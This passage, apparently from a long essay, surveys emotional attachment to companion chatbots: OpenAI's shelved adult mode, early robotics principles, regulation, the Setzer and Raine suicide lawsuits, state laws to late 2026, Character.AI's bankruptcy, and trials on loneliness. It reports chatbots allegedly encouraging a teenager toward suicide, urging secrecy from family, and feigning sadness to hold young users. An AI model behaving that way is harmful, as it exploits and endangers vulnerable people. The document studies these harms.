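Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company had limited the plan to text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography. OpenAI had first promised the feature for December 2025 and then for early 2026. On 9 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed it again to work on more important things. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed the report.

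The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the reasons the Financial Times had gathered for the decision. Engineers were struggling to train a model that would write erotica but never illegal scenes. Some staff could not see what the feature had to do with OpenAI's mission. Two people familiar with the matter said investors had asked why the company should risk its reputation for something with a "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that investors had been frightened by a recent scandal in which Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual images of children. A senior OpenAI employee who had left over adult mode told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

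It is unclear how much the council's objection contributed. It did not stop the plan in January, and work continued for about two months. The reported changes during that time were pressure from investors and a problem the engineers could not solve. OpenAI's public explanation, however, was close to the council's. The company said it wanted long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment before it decided, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". This may not have been the decisive reason, since a company that wants to drop an awkward project has an incentive to give a respectable explanation. But the statement was unusual for a chatbot company, because makers had usually launched first and left critics to prove harm.

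OpenAI has postponed adult mode but has not ruled it out. As of September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while facing a series of lawsuits over harm to young people, as ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI does not allow this version to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. This rule almost satisfies the deception claim, but it applies only to people whom OpenAI takes to be under 18.

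Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, overstates the case by calling the teen version an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot harms adults and could switch the harmful features off. Societies protect children from many things that they let adults choose, so a rule for teenagers is not an admission that adults are being harmed. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI can switch the features off at will. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that tests in October by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that the new safeguards were not working as promised.

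### Who could stop a launch

The table compares the cases. Its entries on the cost of waiting are estimates, since neither company has published its own.

| Decision | Who warned | Who could stop it | Cost of waiting | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing LaMDA, 2020–22 | Internal reviewers, mostly about other risks | Google's executives, who did | Two leading researchers and an early lead | Little threat until ChatGPT |
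| Paying Character.AI, 2024 | DeepMind researchers, in general terms | Google's executives | Perhaps losing the founders for good | Competing for the same talent |
| Releasing GPT-4o's voice, 2024 | OpenAI's own testers and safety staff | OpenAI's executives | Some months of a popular feature | Building similar products |
| Updating GPT-4o, April 2025 | A few expert testers, vaguely | OpenAI's executives | Almost nothing | Hardly relevant |
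| Adult mode, 2026 | Eight advisers and some staff | OpenAI's executives, under pressure from investors | Small, according to investors | Already selling it |

Competition explains some of this. Google held LaMDA back while it had little to fear from rivals, then released Bard within months of ChatGPT's success. But competition cannot explain the April 2025 update, because OpenAI already had a working model and could have kept it for another month without losing anything to Google. The testers lost the argument because they had only an impression to set against the other side's numbers. The same thing had happened with the break reminders, when colleagues faulted the study's size.

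OpenAI's decision to stop adult mode is also difficult to explain by competition, because rivals were already in the market. Replika and Character.AI were well established, and xAI had introduced Ani, a highly sexualised anime character, in 2025. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate that adult AI platforms had increased their share of a market once dominated by OnlyFans from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. OpenAI could easily have argued that people would get erotic chatbots anyway, perhaps from a less careful company, but it stopped, apparently because the feature now threatened its reputation and its relations with investors. Google executives had also feared for their reputation. Neither company treated emotional dependence as a business cost until it led to a scandal or a lawsuit.

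The decision also applied only to OpenAI. Tracey Follows, a futurist Axios interviewed, expects smaller, less corporate firms to supply what the large ones will not. Roughly the same thing happened when Google refused to release LaMDA.

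## From voluntary principles to lawsuits and laws

OpenAI's decision to shelve erotica left every other company free to sell it. Only a government can bind a whole industry. Public bodies had known about emotional attachment to machines for well over a decade. Between 2010 and 2017, a British research council, the British standards body and the European Parliament each raised the concern in an official document, but none of these documents required companies to act.

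### Rule four

In September 2010 Britain's research councils for engineering and for the arts held a retreat for participants from robotics, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group drew up five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The rules appeared online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them as *Principles of Robotics* (2016).

Rule four of the document, which a public body endorsed, prohibited using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. The drafters liked the idea of robot toys that would comfort people who could not keep a pet. But they wrote that once an owner was attached, the manufacturer could claim the toy had needs or desires and make the family pay for them.

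The drafters wanted every owner to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot really was, perhaps by looking it up in a register. They found this rule the hardest of the five to phrase. The rule is weaker than what Sparrow wanted, since it allows simulated feelings as long as nobody exploits them. It also relies on explanation, which had not stopped Weizenbaum's secretary or the children who saw Cog's program from becoming attached.

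Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the engineering council gave the academics who wrote the principles little guidance and had not asked for a document. The council feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and wanted the media to pay more attention to their safety. The academics brought up deception themselves, knowing that this would annoy some of their colleagues. According to Bryson, they agreed with "striking unanimity" that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them, which left room for companies and governments to manipulate people.

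So robotics researchers were much readier to take up the warning in 2010 than AI researchers had been in 1976. Some roboticists still objected that their work required deception, for example to make lonely people less depressed. Bryson replied that this was a question to test by experiment, and that people become emotionally involved with fictional characters without being deceived. The trial comparing Paro with a plush seal, published the following year, gave her argument some support.

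The drafters described their rules as "not intended as hard-and-fast laws". Bryson wanted them to become law, but wrote in 2016 that she had not yet found out how to make that happen. A research council can put pressure on the scientists it funds, but it has no similar power over a company that sells toys or apps.

### A standard that nobody could comply with

The principles did become part of British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots published on 30 April 2016 (BSI, *Robots and robotic devices*, 2016). The standard applied ordinary safety engineering methods to ethics. A designer lists the hazards, judges how likely and how serious each one is, and looks for ways to reduce it. The hazards included deception, addiction and anthropomorphisation, the tendency to see a machine as human.

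The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) reported that the document questioned whether an emotional bond with a robot was desirable, particularly for children and old people. The document also warned of "over-dependence on robots", but gave designers no definite advice on how to respond.

According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on an engineering trade site, BS 8611 offered only guidance, and companies could not claim to comply with it. The standard also did not address "non-embodied autonomous systems", according to its foreword. It therefore did not cover companion apps such as Luka's Replika, which went on sale the year after the standard appeared.

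This was a pity, because the method works quite well on chatbots. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) tried it on an imaginary teddy bear with a chatbot inside. For addiction, they cited the Sharkeys' paper on robot nannies and suggested that the bear might say it needed to sleep. For deception, they cited *In the Hands of Machines* and proposed that the chatbot avoid language that suggests feelings, such as "I like you". They thought parents would rely so heavily on the bear's child-minding function that the designers should remove it.

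Winfield and Winkle admitted that psychological risks are hard to assess because researchers have no agreed measures for some of them. Even so, in a few pages they had turned two old warnings into specific changes to a product. American legislators later required real companies to make very similar changes.

### "Not the time for strong regulation"

The European Parliament had more power than a research council, but it cannot propose EU laws itself and has to ask the European Commission to do so. It made such a request in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. A summary of the committee report behind the resolution called for "special attention" to emotional connections between people and robots, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

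When the European Parliament debated the report the day before the vote, Michał Boni, who spoke for its civil liberties committee, said that people should avoid becoming emotionally dependent on robots. He favored ethical guidance and a code of conduct because this was "not the time for strong regulation". Boni had a reasonable case, since nobody had yet shown that robots made people dependent, and a law written in 2017 would probably have described the wrong machines.

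The resolution's other concerns were easier to turn into law. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) opened with ethical standards and liability for accidents involving driverless cars. The Commission was free to decline the request, and answered in May 2017 with plans for product liability and safety rules, insurance and certification for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. Unlike emotional dependence, a car accident has a victim, a date and a repair bill, and insurers and courts already knew how to deal with all three.

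### Nobody's department

Even an official who took the warnings seriously would have had trouble finding the right agency to act on them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating a disease. Companies that promised friendship made no such claim, so their companion apps were not medical devices, even though people used them that way. The apps were not toys either, though people also used them as toys, and toy regulators deal mainly with physical hazards such as small parts and toxic paint.

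Existing law filled part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. But to call a practice unfair, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. That is very hard to show when customers know they are talking to a program and say it has helped them. Data protection authorities could also act, but only on what a company did with personal information.

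David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general form of this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can show what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

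Companion chatbots fit the dilemma in most respects. A rule on them in 2010 would have faced almost no opposition because there was no industry to object, but its supporters could have offered only interviews, short studies and arguments as evidence. By 2023 there was plenty of evidence of attachment, but the chatbots also had millions of customers.

Two features of the case don't fit so well. The hazard had been foreseen quite accurately in 2010, including the business motive, so officials had a warning but lacked proof. And a chatbot is still technically easy to change once it has millions of users, as Luka showed when it removed erotic role-play from Replika. The users' grief made that change difficult, so the attachment itself had become an obstacle to acting on the warning.

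Collingridge recommended that governments choose technologies that people could still correct after discovering a mistake, and watch closely for mistakes, rather than wait. For companion apps, that might have meant releasing them to small groups, following the users for a year, and planning in advance how to withdraw a feature without hurting anyone. The Principles of Robotics did not include any of these measures.

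### A privacy regulator acts first

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, was the first authority to intervene forcefully. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika's users in Italy. Journalists had found that the app gave children sexual replies. The app asked users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not check their age. The Garante said the app also posed risks to emotionally vulnerable people, because it could affect their mood.

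The Garante argued that Luka could not rely on a contract with its users to justify handling their information, because under Italian law a child cannot make such a contract. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks.

The Garante's findings were about privacy, and it did not establish that Replika made anyone dependent or unwell. It used the privacy law it had, which is why the results were odd. An order meant to protect children and fragile people in Italy was followed by the end of adult customers' romances all over the world, with no plan for the distress this would cause.

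### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, around his fourteenth birthday. He talked for months to several characters, most intensely to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's owner, its two founders and Google in federal court.

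Garcia alleged that the company designed its chatbots to seem like real people, that they drew her son into sexual conversations, and that he withdrew from the rest of his life as a result. She claimed that the app was a defective product sold without adequate warnings. Her complaint quoted the last conversation, in which Sewell told the character that he could come home to her right away and the character urged him to.

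That exchange is terrible to read, but it is unclear what it proves. In an earlier conversation, when Sewell wrote openly about suicide, the character had told him not to talk that way. The program may have been unable to recognise "come home" as a reference to death. His family also said he had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. None of this excuses the app's design. A program that plays a lover to a troubled 14-year-old is dangerous partly because it cannot recognise such things. But to win at trial, Garcia would have had to show that the design caused his death, not merely that he died after the conversation.

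In December 2024 two families in Texas filed a joint suit against the same companies. The mother of a 17-year-old autistic boy alleged that a character had described cutting itself and had expressed sympathy for children who kill parents that limit their screen time. The family of an 11-year-old girl alleged that the app had exposed her to sexual material for almost two years.

The defendants in Florida asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' replies were speech, which its users had a constitutional right to receive. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

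A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide what had happened to Sewell, but her ruling made a trial possible. American websites are generally not liable for what their users post, but a chatbot company's own program writes the words, which makes that protection much harder to claim. If the app was a product, existing law on defective products applied to it without any new legislation from Congress.

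### The Raine case and the Senate

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. After his death his father looked through Adam's phone, expecting messages to friends to explain what had happened, and found thousands of pages of conversation with the chatbot.

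The Raines alleged that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to keep his plans from his family and gave him practical information about suicide. By their count, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also alleged that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the conversations continued.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of service by bypassing its safeguards. Both sides' counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still be harmful to confide in. On the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That would be a particular problem for a companion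 app judged by the length of its conversations.

In August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to young people and how they made money from engagement. Such orders let the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone. Companies must answer them, but the inquiry itself imposes no other duty.

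Five days later Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a mother from Texas testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Raine described how a chatbot his son had used for homework became his confidant. A psychologist from the American Psychological Association and a representative of Common Sense Media also testified, so the senators heard about research as well as individual children. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was working on a way to estimate users' ages.

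On 28 October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. The next day Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company had fought a legal challenge to its design for a year before deciding, about six weeks after the hearing, to give up a large part of its young audience.

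In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. Settling is not an admission of liability, and no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. Conway's decision remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts are free to reject. The families had good reasons to avoid years of litigation, but the public lost the chance to see the companies' internal documents examined in court.

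### Names, transcripts and liability

A handful of deaths is still anecdotal evidence by the standards Lederberg applied to ELIZA. It cannot show how often chatbots harm people, or whether other teenagers are alive because a chatbot persuaded them to get help. Yet within about two years, these deaths led to lawsuits and laws, which the Principles of Robotics, BS 8611 and many works of philosophy had not done.

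One reason was that the victims were known by name and had parents whom senators could question. Turkle's subjects had mostly told her their stories under the usual anonymity of research, and the harm she feared was spread thinly over a whole society. It might also take twenty years to appear, as people found friendship more of an effort than they otherwise would have.

The parents also had transcripts. Chatbot companies store every conversation, and the user's phone may too, so the parents could show exactly what the program had written. This made it hard to dismiss them as people who misunderstood computers. By contrast, nobody knows what Weizenbaum's secretary typed after he left the room, so people have been free to tell her story as they like. Transcripts are imperfect evidence, because each side chooses its own excerpts, and even a complete log leaves out anything in a teenager's life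 that he didn't type.

Lawsuits then gave the companies a financial reason to address emotional dependence. Even before a verdict, a suit meant lawyers' fees and anxious investors. The old warnings could also be used as evidence, which was probably not their intended purpose. To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and an earlier paper by the company's own researchers describing that harm can help show this.

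Liability law, however, works best when an injury is sudden and undeniable, especially if the victim is a child. A 45-year-old man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers his Replika has no obvious case and may not want to sue. The laws that followed the lawsuits also focus largely on sudden, obvious harm and on children.

### The rules in December 2026

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots with its budget in the spring of 2025, before the Raines sued. California's SB 243 followed that October. By September 2026, twelve states had passed such laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states during the year.

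The table gives the main American laws and the date on which each takes effect, where known.

| Law | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that the companion is not human; detect suicidal talk and refer the user to help |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is artificial where users might be misled; publish a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; block sexual images for them |
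| Hawaii's law | In force | Disclosure, a crisis protocol and protections for minors |
| Laws in nine other states, including Colorado, Oregon and Washington | 2027 | Similar, with differences over age checks and which chatbots they cover |
| California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Signed 10 September 2026 | Find out every user's age, or treat everyone as a minor |
| New York's law for minors | From 1 January 2027 | Remove twelve categories of features for users under 18; check ages |

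SB 243 also lets people injured because a company broke the law sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give researchers some of the data they have lacked, but referral counts don't measure how users fared afterwards.

All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to disclose that the chatbot is not a person. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar requirement. Disclosure is a sensible protection against fraud, but it does little to prevent emotional attachment. The characters Sewell Setzer talked to carried a notice that everything they said was made up, and Replika's subscribers never thought it was a person.

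The twelve laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon's law goes further than most by requiring the company to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical practice if someone keeps returning to the subject after the chatbot has given them a helpline. This requirement is a direct response to conversations like Adam Raine's, in which the helpline message had become a routine interruption.

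The rules that come closest to the older warnings apply mainly to children. In most of the twelve states, companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from manipulating minors emotionally or using rewards to prolong their conversations. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could foresee that it was capable of certain harmful exchanges. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar test, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors.

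Newsom then signed a stricter law, SB 1119, evidently named after Adam Raine. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The accompanying bills include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). XiaoIce's developers had set themselves a similar limit in 2018, and Winfield and Winkle had included one in the design of their imaginary bear.

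New York's second law is the most ambitious on deception. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that its twelve categories cover simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before, as well as plainly harmful content such as encouragement of suicide. In a memo, the bill's sponsor describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when a young user leaves, which exploits the child's attachment and makes the child feel guilty. De Freitas and colleagues had recorded similar responses from chatbots when simulated users said goodbye.

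Parts of this law seem close to Sparrow's views, but it is written to protect only users under 18. In practice it may affect adults too. Brinsa points out that its definition can include general-purpose assistants, and that every user gets the child's version until the company has established that they are an adult. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check ages, including at least one that doesn't need a government identity document, and must delete the age data afterwards. People who use a chatbot because it is private may still dislike having to prove their age first.

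In Congress, the GUARD Act would require companies to verify ages and would make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. A federal ban on companion chatbots for minors would be simpler than a dozen different state laws, but the evidence has not settled whether a ban is warranted. Some isolated teenagers may benefit from a well-designed companion, as Bryson suggested about younger children in 2010.

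The Chinese government has addressed emotional dependence in adults more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The rules would bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and extreme emotion and step in when they found them, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. If a user spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation.

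Those duties cover the harm and exploitation claims more fully than the American laws do. But they also intrude on privacy, because a company must analyse its customers' feelings to look for signs of dependence, and in China the state can demand to see the findings. Weizenbaum's users had objected when he suggested reading their conversations overnight.

### Character.AI in court again

The new laws came too late to change much at Character.AI, whose customers had prompted several of them. In its bankruptcy notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) likewise listed potential liabilities from lawsuits and the high cost of the business.

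Character.AI told the court that legal costs had contributed to its downfall, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler. Rijo reports that computing alone accounted for 45% of the company's costs. Other makers of companion apps could therefore conclude that they need cheaper computing rather than a safer product.

The app itself will probably survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), released by the company on 2 December, names the winners of a court-supervised auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and plans to keep the service running. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

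The sale of Character.AI's app includes users' accounts and records of what they have said to their characters. Attorneys general from 42 states objected, arguing that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale involves about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. The company replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer, that users need their histories to continue their conversations, and that no account belonging to anyone under 18 will change hands. A bankruptcy judge in Delaware is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

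## Which of the warnings proved right

Legislators in a dozen American states acted on emotional attachment to chatbots before researchers had settled whether it harms most people who feel it. That may have been prudent, but it doesn't make the early warnings correct, and any that were wrong deserved to be ignored. There was little evidence to judge the warnings by until 2025. Since then, several teams have run randomised trials with hundreds or thousands of people, and others have followed chatbot users for a year.

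### A million users, more or less

Weizenbaum was right that people would bond with a program even while knowing it was one, and his claim is the easiest of the four to judge.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people are emotionally attached to chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, about their use of AI over the past year. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The figures probably differ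 mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Somebody who asks ChatGPT how to word an apology to his sister may or may not call that emotional support, but it doesn't mean he is attached to the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that 0.15% of them would be about 1.2 million people.

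This number could be much too low as a count of emotional bonds. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence. Someone who is fond of ChatGPT but still sees her friends would not count.

The 1.2 million figure could also be much too high, because software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote but gives no error rate, and it warns that its estimates may change materially.

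An experiment provides the best evidence that chatbots create bonds and don't merely attract people who were looking for them. Kirk and colleagues assigned each of 2,028 participants one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold to warm, to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who got the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Since the researchers decided who got which version, the difference must come from how the program behaved.

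At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or skip it to save time, and 44% said goodbye. Some of this may have been politeness. But in a parallel study, people who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier, were much less likely to say goodbye. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Weizenbaum was wrong to call the reaction delusional. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used chatbots socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who felt intimately bonded with it. People could reach deep companionship with the AI without believing that it had a mind. Lederberg suggested something similar about ELIZA's users.

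### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers still disagree about whether these bonds are attachment in psychologists' strict sense and whether some users are addicted. This is partly because they are measuring different things.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that many researchers adapted their questionnaires from studies of addiction to smartphones, social media or the internet, while others wrote their own. Some of the new questionnaires risk confusing emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool, and others ask about strong attachment without measuring any sign of dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research in which users felt "incompleteness" when they could not reach an AI system. Some researchers take this as evidence of an emotional bond, but a student may feel incomplete without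 ChatGPT just because they need it to finish an essay.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbot addiction is real and divides it into escapist role-play, reliance on pseudo-social companions, and "epistemic rabbit holes". Only reliance on companions involves anything like a relationship, so even if all three are addictions, the other two have little to do with what Weizenbaum or Turkle warned about.

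*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a new 15-item scale of attachment to AI, tested on 1,259 people. The scale measures feelings of closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. These are worth measuring, but psychologists use other features to distinguish attachment from liking. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is a particular individual whom a person seeks out when distressed and relies on as a base for facing the world.

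A definition that could settle the dispute would therefore need tests that a merely pleasant program would fail. For example, a person is attached to a chatbot if:

1. she turns to this particular chatbot when she is frightened or upset;
2. talking to it calms her more than an equally pleasant distraction does;
3. knowing that it is available makes her more willing to take on difficult things;
4. losing it distresses her, and an equally capable replacement does not end the distress.

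Replika's users and the #Keep4o protesters seem to meet the fourth test, as did the children who wanted their own Furby mended. There is much less evidence on the second and third, but researchers could check both by giving volunteers a mildly stressful task, such as a speech, and comparing those who had just talked to their own companion with those who had talked to an unfamiliar one.

Addiction needs a separate definition that includes repeated failure to cut down and continued use despite serious harm. Researchers would also have to show that the problem is not just a symptom of earlier depression or loneliness. A person could meet one definition without meeting the other. A man who talks to his Replika after every bad day and then sleeps well might be attached but not addicted, while a student who stays up until four every night, each time talking to a new character, might be addicted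 without being attached to any of them.

The editorial's author hypothesizes that how badly a person copes when a bond has to change, rather than how strong the bond is, predicts lasting trouble. De Freitas similarly distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment to AI, according to Harvard's D3, and thinks the dysfunctional kind may develop when a companion responds inconsistently. If he is right, companies could do harm by changing a companion often as well as by making it too lovable.

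None of this affects whether the bonding claim was right, because the claim requires only that people feel a bond. This matters more to a doctor deciding how to help a patient, or to a court deciding whether a product is addictive.

### A few minutes a day

The claim that these bonds leave people worse off has attracted the most research and is the hardest to judge. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that gave OpenAI's researchers the idea of suggesting breaks. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive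 use.

The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that voice had small advantages over text and that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier. In a revised version that October, the team found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Heavier users still ended the month lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

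But participants chose how long they used the chatbot, so the unhappiness may have come first. On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so both declines might have happened anyway.

Kirk and colleagues' trial has a related limit, since it compared warm chatbots with cold ones. The estimated difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero. The margin of error ruled out a difference larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. Loneliness and social connection did not differ clearly either. After four weeks, people who used a warm chatbot were fonder of it than those who used a cold one, but they were not measurably better or worse off.

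Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, than those assigned to argue about government policy. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had no effect on emotional health, which is mildly reassuring because in 2024 OpenAI had named memory as a possible source of dependence.

The trial's most worrying result is that some participants seemed to want the chatbot more as they liked it less. Psychologists distinguish "wanting" from "liking". People usually want what they like, but a gambler may crave a game he has stopped enjoying. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of their participants as showing signs of this pattern, because they grew sadder at each parting while rating the chatbot as less likeable and engaging. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one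 more person showed the pattern. When people with a warm chatbot who discussed emotional subjects were compared with people with a cold one who discussed politics, the difference was one more person in every 11.

This looks like an early stage of dependence, but it is only a trend in some ratings over four weeks and doesn't show that anyone had tried to stop and failed. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sorry to see something end even if they had begun to find it dull.

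These trials also give little support to the view that companions are good for people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships.

### Relief that fades

The main evidence that companions help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and others. In one of its experiments, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. This appears to contradict the trial with the word games.

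The two are easier to reconcile if relief and lasting change are different things. A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) measured both in 296 new university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who texted Sam did no better than those who kept a journal.

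Yet Petrova (2026) explains in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students did feel less bad immediately after texting Sam, much as they did after texting a person, but the small improvements did not accumulate. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed far less towards Sam than towards each other. The researchers suspect that caring for somebody is part of what makes a friendship work. A fellow student can also invite you to a party, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

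The human pairs had an unfair advantage because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start. The trial does not test Colby's old argument, which was about people who have nobody, because the researchers could supply a friendly stranger. But it does weaken the assumption that the only alternative to a machine is nothing, since pairing students with each other costs very little.

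Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research suggesting that a companion with simulated emotional intelligence can improve its user's mental health but may also damage their offline relationships. Researchers who asked users only how they felt would judge such a companion a success.

### Which comes first

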